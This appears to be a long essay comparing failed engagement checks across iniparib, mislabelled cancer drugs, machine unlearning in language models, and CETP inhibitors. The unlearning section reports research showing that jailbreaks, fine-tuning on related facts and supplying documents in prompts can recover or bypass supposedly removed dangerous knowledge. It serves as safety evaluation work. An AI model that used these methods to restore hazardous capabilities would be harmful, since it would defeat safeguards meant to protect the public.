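*The role of PARP in DNA repair and its therapeutic exploitation*, a review from the time, describes the iniparib study as the first phase 3 trial of a PARP inhibitor and says its result was clearly a setback for the field. According to Garber, olaparib later produced no response in any of 16 patients who had triple-negative breast cancer without BRCA mutations, and research on it in breast cancer stopped.

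In December 2011 AstraZeneca stopped developing olaparib for ovarian cancer too. One phase 2 trial had found it no better than a standard chemotherapy drug at delaying progression. Another, study 19, had found that it delayed progression compared with placebo but did not lengthen survival. Other companies cancelled trials, and Pfizer and Merck licensed their PARP inhibitors to two small firms, Clovis and Tesaro. Scott Kaufmann of the Mayo Clinic recalled clinicians saying they didn't want to open any more trials of these drugs, according to The Scientist's *Failed Drugs Expose Preclinical Blunders*.

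Iniparib's failure was only partly responsible for this, because olaparib also had disappointing results. But iniparib failed first and in a much larger trial, which probably made it easier to see olaparib's mixed results as part of a pattern.

### What the laboratory tests found

Kaufmann's laboratory then compared iniparib with olaparib and veliparib, two better-studied PARP inhibitors, in *Failure of iniparib to inhibit poly(ADP-Ribose) polymerase in vitro* (2012). The paper reports three tests. A drug that blocks PARP should reduce the amount of the chain molecule that PARP makes in living cells. It should also kill cells that lack a repair gene such as BRCA2 more readily than cells that have it, and make cells more sensitive to topoisomerase I poisons, a type of chemotherapy that damages DNA. Olaparib and veliparib, which served as positive controls, passed all three tests, while iniparib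 had little or no effect in any of them. Iniparib also failed to make cells more sensitive to gemcitabine, one of the two drugs that patients had received with it. At concentrations above 40 micromoles per litre, it killed normal cells as well as cancerous ones.

*Iniparib nonselectively modifies cysteine-containing proteins in tumor cells* (2012) reported a second set of experiments with the same result. Neither iniparib nor the reactive substance that forms from it inhibited PARP, in enzyme tests or in cells. The reactive substance instead attached to many proteins that contain cysteine, a common amino acid, and none of these was an intended target. Iniparib therefore lacked the second and third of Pfizer's pillars, binding to the intended target and changing its activity.

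The developers had tested whether iniparib acted on the enzyme PARP. *Tissue-Based Approaches to Study Pharmacodynamic Endpoints in Early Phase Oncology Clinical Trials* describes how early trials measured PARP activity in patients' blood cells to confirm this and to choose a dose. But the same review found no published evidence that iniparib had blocked PARP in patients' tumours, and it isn't clear what the blood test was measuring. Running olaparib through the same test as a positive control might have exposed the problem.

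Iniparib also had a warning sign in its structure, an aromatic nitro group, which many experienced medicinal chemists consider risky because it can turn into something highly reactive. *Choose and Use Your Chemical Probe Wisely to Explore Cancer Biology* makes this point and argues that the tests of iniparib's mechanism should have come much earlier. This seems right, because the tests needed only cells, mice and standard laboratory methods.

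Iniparib's mildness was also suspicious. True PARP inhibitors suppress the bone marrow, which limits the dose patients can take, and Garber notes that this side effect probably comes from blocking PARP itself. Iniparib's phase 1 trials never reached a dose that patients could not tolerate, and in phase 2 it added no significant toxicity to the chemotherapy. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggested that the drug might be sparing healthy cells, whose other repair route still worked. In hindsight, a better explanation is that it wasn't blocking PARP in any cells. When a drug lacks a side effect that every other drug with the same target has, someone should check whether it is reaching the target.

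Sanofi ended its research on iniparib only in June 2013, after the drug had failed in lung cancer as well, as Dimond reports.

### How the true inhibitors recovered

The laboratory results gave companies a reason to disregard iniparib's results when judging PARP inhibitors. Andrew Allen, the chief medical officer of Clovis, told Garber that his company considered the iniparib data "completely irrelevant to the class". Clovis was developing a PARP inhibitor, so Allen had an interest in saying this, but the evidence supports him.

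AstraZeneca meanwhile went back to study 19 and tested almost all the patients for BRCA mutations. Among patients with a mutation, the median time to progression was 11.2 months on olaparib and 4.3 months on placebo, a gap twice as large as in the whole trial. AstraZeneca restarted the ovarian cancer programme after a delay of at least two years.

AstraZeneca picked out its subgroup after the trial had ended, and researchers are right to distrust such subgroups. But it was more credible than iniparib's subgroup of previously treated patients because the narrow hypothesis had predicted it years earlier. Later trials tested the prediction properly. *PARP inhibitors*, a review of the class, describes two phase 3 trials in patients with inherited BRCA mutations and metastatic HER2-negative breast cancer, which includes triple-negative disease. Olaparib in one trial and talazoparib in the other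 delayed progression significantly longer than chemotherapy did, and the FDA approved both drugs. Neither trial had shown a significant gain in survival when the review appeared.

### What the iniparib trials showed about PARP

Since iniparib did not engage PARP, its phase 3 failure says almost nothing about PARP as a target. The encouraging phase 2 result had not supported the target either, though far fewer people seem to have worried about that at the time. The inputs from the earlier worked example show how large this mistake can be. A team starts with a probability of 0.40 that its target is valid, and its trial succeeds. If the team is certain that its compound engaged the target, the probability rises to

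(0.40 × 0.80) / (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.05) = 0.32 / 0.35 ≈ 0.91.

If the compound certainly did not engage the target, a success leaves the probability at 0.40, just as a failure does. Anyone who trusted iniparib's label as a PARP inhibitor in early January 2011 would have become far too confident in PARP as a target, and the disappointing result three weeks later partly corrected that overconfidence.

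The evidence against the broad hypothesis, that blocking PARP helps patients with triple-negative breast cancer even if they have no BRCA mutation, comes from drugs other than iniparib. In one trial, none of 16 patients with triple-negative breast cancer and no BRCA mutation responded to olaparib. If the true response rate were a fifth, the chance of that result would be about 3 per cent. *Triple negative breast cancer*, a review, describes a trial that gave veliparib with temozolomide, a chemotherapy drug, to 41 patients with metastatic breast cancer. Responses were essentially limited to patients with BRCA mutations, who went a median of 5.5 months without progression, compared with 1.8 months for the others. Both trials were small, and neither used the chemotherapy that patients received with iniparib. But they are better evidence about PARP in triple-negative breast cancer than the 519-patient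 iniparib trial, because olaparib and veliparib do block the enzyme.

So a doctor who concluded in 2011 that PARP inhibitors would not help most patients with triple-negative breast cancer may well have been right, but iniparib was not evidence for that conclusion. The same conclusion about patients with BRCA mutations was wrong.

### Other drugs with the wrong label

Wrong labels are hard to correct. The review *Role of PARP in TNBC* mentions the phase 3 failure but still calls iniparib the first potent PARP1 inhibitor. As evidence of potency, it cites the concentrations at which iniparib acts on cancer cells, which start at 40 micromoles per litre. An effect on cancer cells does not show that the drug works by inhibiting PARP1.

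In *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019) looked for the same problem in ten other cancer drugs. The drugs had six supposed targets in total, and the team used CRISPR, a gene-editing method, to delete each one from cancer cells. Five of the targets were proteins that cancer cells were thought to need to grow, but the cells grew just as well when each was deleted. The drugs also killed cells that lacked the supposed target as effectively as cells that had it, so they must have been working in some other way.

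The cells' growth without the protein is evidence against the target hypothesis, and this finding doesn't depend on any compound. The drugs still work in cells without the protein, which is evidence that their stated mechanism is wrong. This second finding also answers the objection to the first that jamming a protein might do more damage than removing it, because if the drugs killed cells by jamming the protein, cells without it should have survived.

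Jason Sheltzer, whose laboratory did the work, described the controls in a 2022 talk, *Off-target Activity of Targeted Therapies Undergoing Clinical Trials in Cancer*. His group deleted a gene in some cells of a culture, marked those cells with a fluorescent protein and tracked whether their share of the culture fell. Deleting genes that cells need to copy DNA reduced that share by a factor of 50 to 200, so the method could detect an essential gene. Deleting the genes for the drug targets had no such effect. In case some of the target protein had survived the editing, the group also grew new cell lines from single edited cells and confirmed with two different antibodies that the protein was gone, but the result did not change.

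The original evidence for these targets came mostly from drugs and from RNA interference, an older method of turning genes down. One published experiment had used RNA interference to lower the protein PAK4 in colon cancer cells, and the cells died. Evidence like this encouraged Pfizer to take a PAK4 inhibitor into trials. Sheltzer repeated the experiment and got the same result, but the treatment also killed colon cancer cells that had no PAK4. Both the drugs and the RNA were killing cells by unintended routes, even though the two kinds of evidence seemed to confirm each other.

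By 2022 the group had tested 12 drugs, which had gone into about 30 clinical trials, and none of them depended on its supposed target. The group chose which drugs to study, so the result doesn't show that most cancer drugs are mislabeled, and in a random sample more drugs would probably depend on their supposed targets. The experiments also used cancer cells in the laboratory, so they can't rule out that a target matters in a patient's body, for instance through the immune system. Still, they show that drugs can reach patients before anyone has run a fairly simple test of how they work.

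The group identified the actual target of one drug, OTS964, which was supposed to inhibit a protein called PBK. The researchers exposed colon cancer cells to a nearly lethal dose and sequenced the genes of the few survivors. Every resistant line they examined had the same mutation in a different protein, CDK11. When they put that mutation into fresh cancer cells, those cells became resistant too. Many cancer cells do need CDK11, and Sheltzer knew of no earlier drug against it.

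## Machine unlearning: methods that hid knowledge instead of removing it

Machine unlearning means altering a trained AI model so that it no longer holds specific knowledge. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to privacy regulations, which raised the question of how a company could remove a person's data from a model. The early standard required the altered model to be indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the data. A large language model has billions of weights, the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it has learned. Retraining the model on request costs far too much, so researchers turned to cheaper edits.

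Safety researchers took up unlearning for a different purpose, to remove dangerous knowledge from language models. These models learn from huge amounts of text, some of which could help a person make a weapon or break into a computer system. Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get round a refusal with a prompt called a jailbreak. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that an unlearned model would be safer even after a jailbreak, because it would have no dangerous knowledge to give away. The approach here is the claim that a model without dangerous knowledge cannot help anyone misuse it. Each method of removing the knowledge is a technique, and an engagement check has to show that the knowledge is gone.

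### A technique that passed its first check

Li and colleagues wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also built CUT, a technique that works on a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. They measured how the activations differed between a prompt that described the model as a novice in a subject and one that described it as an expert. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) so that its activations on dangerous text moved in the novice direction while those on ordinary encyclopedia text stayed the same. Later studies usually test RMU, a technique from the same team that pushes the activations in a random direction instead.

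CUT lowered the open model Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, where random guessing would score 25. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent, but it also lost a lot of harmless knowledge about virology and computer security.

To check whether the knowledge was gone, the team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance. The team also ran an automated jailbreak on a larger model. It succeeded against the original in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. They concluded that CUT does not "merely mask or hide" the information.

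Neither test was strong enough to support that conclusion. The jailbreak test used only two questions. The probes could detect only what appeared in the activations, which CUT had deliberately disturbed, so they could have missed knowledge that remained in the weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that probes also find little in RMU models that people can still jailbreak. Iniparib's developers had likewise relied on a test that did not establish what their drug was doing.

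### Retraining on some facts to bring back others

Deeb and Roger start from a definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If a model has truly lost the answer, its weights should give no clue to which year is right. In symbols, let *Y* be the answer, *θ* the original weights and *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete when

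*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. They can't calculate this directly for a real network, so they estimate it by experiment.

The experiment requires facts that can't be inferred from one another. One of Deeb and Roger's sets consists of the years of major twentieth-century events, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975 and the release of Pac-Man in 1980. They divided the facts into five groups of 157 and applied an unlearning technique to all of them. They then retrained the model on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth. Relearning when Pac-Man was released can't teach the model when Juan Carlos became king. But if unlearning has only made the model suppress answers of this kind, retraining it on some of them may cause it to give the others again.

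They tested three techniques on Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. One was RMU. Another, gradient difference, trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly and other text well. The third trains it on wrong answers. They measured the result as

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining),

with both accuracies taken on the fifth group. For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge body of text, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every technique. These were settings that cost the model no more than 5 per cent of its accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep.

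The recovery rate needs careful interpretation because a model can guess some answers correctly. If the original model scores 80 per cent, a model that had lost all the tested knowledge would still get 25 per cent of four-choice questions right, a recovery rate of 31 per cent. A rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 70 per cent, so the technique would have removed little. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on other material fell to 25 per cent, retraining brought back much of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

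Their controls make other explanations of the result unlikely. They invented a list of people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen any of them on part of the list. It scored at most 31.2 per cent on the rest, so retraining on some birth years taught it very little about the others.

They also needed a positive control to check that the test could find hidden knowledge. They taught a model the birthdays while allowing only the first half of its layers to change, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the knowledge had to still be there. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the chosen birthdays from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining raised it to 83 per cent.

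One result with the invented birthdays favoured unlearning. When a model had learned them through ordinary fine-tuning, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. The first two techniques may really erase facts that a model learned late, so anyone who tests unlearning only on freshly taught facts may overrate it. An earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite result because some names appeared twice with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger corrected the list and reported the change.

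A high recovery rate is good evidence that a technique hid the knowledge, but a low rate doesn't prove that the technique removed it. If a technique hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts would not recover the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

### Identical outputs from different weights

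In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) help explain why these techniques fail. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until their outputs were almost indistinguishable, so the bilingual model appeared to have lost its Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model.

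The team also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. The results were similar in arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills. Fine-tuning can evidently give a model the right outputs while leaving the old knowledge in its weights, so testing outputs alone cannot serve as an engagement check.

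Training a new model to copy an existing one is called distillation, and Lee and colleagues turned it into a technique. They first apply ordinary unlearning, which suppresses the unwanted outputs, and then distil the result into a fresh model. The fresh model learns the suppressed behaviour without inheriting the weights behind it. Since this costs nearly as much as training from scratch, they also tried damaging the old weights only partly:

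new weights = (1 − *α*) × old weights + *α* × *β* × random noise.

Here *α* sets how much of the old network to overwrite and *β* sets the strength of the noise. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until its wanted abilities return. A larger *α* makes the model more resistant to relearning but takes more computing. At the strongest setting, the technique matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing.

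The results were weaker on a task closer to real use. With Gemma-2-2B and Li and colleagues' questions, the technique slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge scores by 4.88 per cent, and other techniques had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled on too little text. The subject may be another reason, since Korean is much easier to separate from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology.

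### Filtering the training data

Developers can also try to stop a model from learning the material at all. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their stronger filter removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents by dropping every document with at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology. A weaker version used a classifier to readmit harmless documents late in training.

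Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on Li and colleagues' biology questions, so the researchers first removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder format that didn't show the choices together, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They showed no loss of general ability.

The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the filtered subject matter over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. One of those methods was circuit breaking, which disrupts a network's processing of harmful text. When the team fine-tuned on Wikipedia text unrelated to the subject, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Unrelated text could hardly have taught the circuit-breaking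 models dangerous biology, so they must have had that knowledge all along.

Filtering training data may have a larger effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tested removing either individual tokens or whole documents. With tokens removed, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30.

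Other 2026 results are less favourable to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also filtered out medical text, then counted how many tokens of medical articles a model needed before it could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. They compared filtering alone with their own technique, which filters the data and also adds a step after every 50 training steps that makes the model worse at predicting medical text.

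| Technique | Tokens needed, model with 113 million weights | Tokens needed, model with 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel and seems a very low barrier compared with the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' test. The two results may not conflict, since a model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their vocabulary and style without learning the specific facts that an exam tests. Still, how durable filtering appears depends on how it is measured.

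Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a technique that steers what a model learns about a subject into a designated set of weights, which developers can then delete. When some documents were mislabeled, it removed biology knowledge better than filtering did. Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. Evo 2, for example, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Yet *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers had not yet established how well this safeguard resists tampering in such models.

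### What the failures refuted

Deeb and Roger's results refute the claim that RMU and similar edits remove what a model learned in pretraining. Because the edits did not remove that knowledge, the results provide almost no evidence on whether removing it would make a model safer. Similarly, a drug team that is certain its compound missed its target learns almost nothing about whether hitting the target would treat the disease.

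The failures count against the whole class of techniques that briefly fine-tune an existing network. All three that Deeb and Roger tested do this, and Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests why it leaves knowledge behind. Another variation would probably fail the same way, as AstraZeneca's near-identical back-up molecules did. Filtering and distillation work differently, so RMU's failures are weak evidence about whether they would fail too.

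Some developers might answer that they meant only to hide the knowledge. *Position* (2026) argues that many methods called unlearning only suppress outputs, and that the term should be reserved for methods that aim to match a model retrained without the data. Hiding could be enough for a model that people can use only through a company's servers, and Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require complete removal. But a technique meant only to hide knowledge still has to withstand jailbreaks, and Deeb and Roger cite work in which people jailbroke RMU by hand. Li and colleagues had claimed removal, so it was fair to test for it.

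### How removed knowledge can return

*UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that even perfect unlearning is insufficient, because a user can put the missing knowledge in the prompt and the model can then act as if that knowledge had never been removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

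This result counts against the approach itself, because filtering had kept the knowledge out as intended and the models could still use it once someone supplied it. Adding circuit breaking made the models resist these questions, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied document. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to systems that also have search tools and a memory, where tests of the model alone can't establish that knowledge has been removed from the system.

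O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can search for the document could simply read it, so the model adds little. That answer is reasonable when the document is all a person needs, but less convincing when the person needs help understanding it or working out why an experiment failed. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning partly to prevent models from giving that kind of help. Removal still has a narrower use, when the knowledge is hard to find and the model can't look it up.

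Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make it harder to turn models toxic. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests.

A harder objection to assess is that a capable model might infer a missing fact from the ordinary science it has kept. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal deliberately excludes facts that a model could guess. Rathi and Radford recall an older case that hints at the problem. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. This shows how much a model can learn from traces that a filter misses, but not that it can infer facts that were absent from its training data.

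Rathi and Radford's own results suggest the opposite, since the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. But they measured this gap by how well the models predicted text, and their largest model was small. O'Brien and colleagues' models were larger but still weaker than other open models of their size. A proper test would be to take a much stronger filtered model, confirm that it lacked certain facts, and give it time to derive them from what it did know. If it usually succeeded, better filters would not solve the problem, and the approach would be in serious doubt.

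## CETP inhibitors: four discontinued drugs and a changed rationale

Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. Pfizer, Roche, Eli Lilly and Merck each ran a large trial of a drug that blocks CETP, mainly hoping to raise HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind. Each company then dropped its drug. In September 2026 the European Commission approved a fifth CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, for lowering LDL cholesterol.

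Iniparib and RMU failed without making the change their developers had claimed. Ordinary cholesterol tests showed that the CETP inhibitors did act on their target, so their failures are better evidence about that target. Researchers still needed over ten years to interpret those failures, partly because the first drug was toxic and partly because raising HDL was probably the wrong reason to expect any of the drugs to work.

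### The HDL hypothesis

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles of fat and protein. LDL particles can deposit it in artery walls, while HDL particles can pick it up from tissues and return it to the liver. CETP transfers cholesterol from HDL to LDL and related particles, and moves triglycerides, another type of fat, the other way. Blocking CETP should therefore leave more cholesterol in HDL and less in LDL.

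In population studies, people with higher HDL cholesterol have less cardiovascular disease. *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* (Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues, 2017) notes that this holds even among people who take statins. Mutations that disable CETP lead to much higher HDL and lower LDL, and according to the review *Novel and Emerging LDL-C Lowering Strategies*, this observation sparked interest in blocking the protein. Animal results were also encouraging. Pfizer's torcetrapib inhibited the growth of fatty deposits in the arteries of rabbits, according to *Roles of peripheral lipoproteins and cholesteryl ester transfer protein*.

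The main reason for pursuing CETP was the HDL hypothesis, the claim that raising HDL cholesterol protects the heart. The target hypothesis, that blocking CETP protects the heart, could be true even if HDL made no difference, because blocking CETP could prevent heart attacks by lowering LDL. The population studies could not show that HDL itself protects anyone, since people with high HDL may be healthier for other reasons, such as exercising more.

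### Torcetrapib: a harm with two possible causes

The ILLUMINATE trial tested torcetrapib in 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk. All took atorvastatin, and about half also took torcetrapib. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL cholesterol by 72 per cent and lowered LDL cholesterol by 25 per cent. Patients taking it nevertheless had major cardiovascular events at a rate 25 per cent higher than the others (hazard ratio 1.25, 95% confidence interval 1.09–1.44) and died at a rate 58 per cent higher (1.58, 1.14–2.19), although either cholesterol change should have improved their outcomes. Pfizer halted the trial in December 2006. According to NEJM Clinician, the median follow-up was 550 days, compared with a planned average of 4.5 years.

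Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, lowered potassium, and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. These looked like off-target effects and might have caused the deaths. But the investigators could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself dangerous, which would make every drug in the class dangerous.

The trial's data conflicted on what caused the extra deaths. Deaths were more common among patients with a large fall in potassium or a large rise in bicarbonate, which suggests that the hormonal effect was to blame. Yet patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). Many of the extra deaths weren't cardiovascular. *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoproteins in Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* reports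 49 cardiovascular deaths with torcetrapib compared with 35 without it, and 40 deaths from other causes compared with 20.

Even a clean correlation between falling potassium and death would have left doubt about whether the deaths came from raised aldosterone or from blocking CETP. A patient who absorbs more of a drug is likely to show all its effects more strongly, so the patients whose potassium fell most may also have had the most strongly blocked CETP. Separating the two explanations required testing another compound that blocked CETP without affecting aldosterone.

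Imaging studies had meanwhile found that torcetrapib did not affect the progression of atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, according to Rader's editorial on the trial. This was early evidence against the HDL hypothesis, but it was weak because the drug also raised blood pressure, which could have cancelled out a benefit.

Opinion about CETP as a drug target changed faster than the evidence did. Southan, Boppana and colleagues (2011), in *Analysis of in vitro bioactivity data extracted from drug discovery literature*, ranked human proteins by how many compounds researchers had tested against them. While drafting the paper, they chose CETP as their example of a failed target because of torcetrapib. Within months, Merck's anacetrapib had a more successful phase 3 result, so the team changed the passage to say that it remained an open question how far late failures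 count against a target. They were right to withdraw the example, but the new result was no evidence that blocking CETP prevented heart attacks. The anacetrapib trial that would measure heart attacks was still running in 2013.

### Dalcetrapib and evacetrapib: no harm and no benefit

Later CETP inhibitors had to be tested for torcetrapib's off-target effects, including in dedicated studies of blood pressure. *Obicetrapib*, a review of the whole class, attributes these effects to features of torcetrapib's chemical structure that none of the later drugs has.

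Roche tested dalcetrapib in patients who had recently had a heart attack or unstable angina. The drug raised HDL cholesterol by about 30 per cent, left LDL cholesterol unchanged and did not reduce cardiovascular events. Roche stopped development in 2012.

Supporters of the HDL hypothesis could reasonably say that dalcetrapib was too weak. *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies*, a review written before the next two trials had finished, describes it as a weaker inhibitor and still lists the others as treatments to raise HDL. But because dalcetrapib did not lower LDL, it came closer than any other CETP inhibitor to testing HDL alone. Its failure is what one would expect if raising HDL does nothing, though it could also mean that a 30 per cent rise was too small.

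ACC's *A Study of Dalcetrapib in Patients Hospitalized for an Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2013) raises another possibility, that the size and density of HDL particles matter more than total HDL cholesterol. It also reports that dalcetrapib, like torcetrapib, raised systolic blood pressure, which it suggests could be an effect of the whole class. After two failed drugs, CETP could still have been a good target, a useless one or a dangerous one.

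The trial of Eli Lilly's evacetrapib was a much stronger test of whether a potent CETP inhibitor could reduce cardiovascular events. Lincoff and colleagues argued that the earlier trials had not settled this because one drug had been toxic and the other weak. They randomly assigned 12,092 patients in 36 countries to evacetrapib or placebo alongside their usual treatment. After three months, evacetrapib had raised HDL cholesterol by 133 per cent and lowered LDL cholesterol by 31 per cent. After a median of 26 months on treatment, 12.9 per cent of the evacetrapib group and 12.8 per cent of the placebo group had died of cardiovascular causes, had a heart attack or stroke, or needed hospital care for unstable angina or a procedure to reopen a coronary artery. The hazard ratio was 1.01 (0.91–1.11).

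This result is strong evidence that blocking CETP did not cause torcetrapib's toxicity. Evacetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by nearly twice as much as torcetrapib, so it presumably blocked CETP at least as thoroughly. If blocking CETP had caused the extra deaths in ILLUMINATE, patients on evacetrapib should also have died more often than those on placebo. Instead, they died slightly less often (*P* = 0.04). The difference is poor evidence of a benefit, because the analysis was exploratory and the trial had missed its main goal, but it is very hard to reconcile with the idea that blocking CETP caused the 58 per cent rise in deaths in ILLUMINATE.

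Evacetrapib more than doubled patients' HDL cholesterol without apparent benefit, which is evidence against the HDL hypothesis. The drug also improves the blood's capacity to draw cholesterol out of cells, the main way HDL is supposed to benefit the arteries. That makes it harder to argue that the drug raised the wrong kind of HDL.

*Newer and Emerging LDL-C Lowering Agents and Implications for ASCVD Residual Risk* calls the lack of benefit surprising, because the drug lowered LDL about as much as a moderate dose of a statin does. It suggests that the trial, at just over two years, may have been too short. The patients also started with fairly low LDL, since nearly all took statins and the trial generally admitted people only if their LDL was already at or near its target. Their average at the start was about 81 milligrams per decilitre, so a 31 per cent fall was only about 25 milligrams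 per decilitre.

Lincoff and colleagues designed the trial to have an 84 per cent chance of detecting a 13.5 per cent reduction in events. The result's confidence interval included reductions of up to 9 per cent, so the trial was good evidence against a large benefit but much weaker evidence against a small one. Lilly stopped the trial in October 2015 on the advice of the independent board monitoring its data.

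### Anacetrapib and the turn to LDL

Merck had first tested anacetrapib in DEFINE, a trial in 1,623 patients with coronary disease. The drug raised HDL cholesterol by 138 per cent, lowered LDL cholesterol by 40 per cent and showed none of torcetrapib's off-target effects. The outcome trial, REVEAL, enrolled adults over 50 with atherosclerotic disease. Anacetrapib reduced major coronary events (coronary deaths, heart attacks and procedures to reopen coronary arteries). The benefit was modest, and *Familial Hypercholesterolemia* notes that most of it appeared only after years of treatment. Follow-up to 6.4 years still showed fewer events. Merck nevertheless ended development, which *Novel and Emerging LDL-C Lowering Strategies* attributes to the small benefit.

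| Drug | Company | Change in HDL cholesterol | Change in LDL cholesterol | Effect on cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | Pfizer | +72% | −25% | 25% higher rate, and more deaths |
| Dalcetrapib | Roche | about +30% | none | no reduction |
| Evacetrapib | Eli Lilly | +133% | −31% | no reduction |
| Anacetrapib | Merck | +104% | −40% in DEFINE | modest reduction |

The size of the rise in HDL did not predict how patients fared. Evacetrapib raised HDL the most and did not reduce events, while anacetrapib raised it less but did reduce them. *Achieving More Optimal Lipid Control with Non-Statin Lipid Lowering Therapy*, a 2025 review, attributes anacetrapib's benefit to a fall in non-HDL cholesterol, the cholesterol carried by LDL and related particles.

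This is hard to prove with a trial of anacetrapib, because the drug changes HDL and LDL at once. The reviewers therefore also rely on Mendelian randomisation, which compares people who have inherited different gene variants, largely by chance. People with less active CETP have fewer cardiovascular events, and the difference is associated with their lower LDL. The effects of inheriting less CETP and less HMG-CoA reductase, the enzyme that statins block, are additive. Both lines of evidence suggest that CETP inhibitors protect the heart in roughly the way statins do, if they protect it at all.

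CETP thus had the kind of genetic support that generally predicts a better chance of success, but researchers first interpreted it as evidence about HDL. A gene variant that lowers disease risk can identify a useful drug target without showing which of the variant's effects lowers the risk.

The LDL explanation fits three of the four drugs fairly easily. Dalcetrapib did not lower LDL and did not help. Anacetrapib lowered it and helped a little, and torcetrapib's toxicity can account for the harm it did. Evacetrapib fits only if its trial was too short or its patients' LDL was already too low. Anacetrapib's benefit appeared late, which makes the short trial a more plausible excuse, but people came up with that excuse after seeing evacetrapib's result.

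A rise in HDL cholesterol reliably showed that a drug was inhibiting CETP, but it was a bad surrogate endpoint, like the suppression of premature heartbeats in the arrhythmia trials. LDL is a better surrogate because lowering it with statins prevents heart attacks. It is still insufficient, since an LDL test cannot detect harm that a drug causes in other ways. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter and still increased deaths.

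### Obicetrapib and the PREVAIL trial

NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026) is developing obicetrapib, a potent CETP inhibitor, to lower LDL cholesterol in people whose existing treatment isn't enough. The 2025 review reports LDL reductions of 40 to 50 per cent. Obicetrapib also raises HDL cholesterol by as much as 165 per cent, more than any of the four discontinued drugs, but the company no longer makes that its main selling point.

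*Safety and Efficacy of Obicetrapib in Patients at High Cardiovascular Risk* (Nicholls, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of BROADWAY, one of the drug's phase 3 trials. According to the company's account, reported by the investor news service MarketBeat, LDL cholesterol fell by 41 per cent at week 12 in an analysis that combined BROADWAY with another trial, BROOKLYN. This was an on-treatment analysis, which leaves out the effect of patients who stop taking their tablets. The company also says that patients on obicetrapib in BROADWAY had 21 per cent fewer cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes and procedures to reopen arteries over one year.

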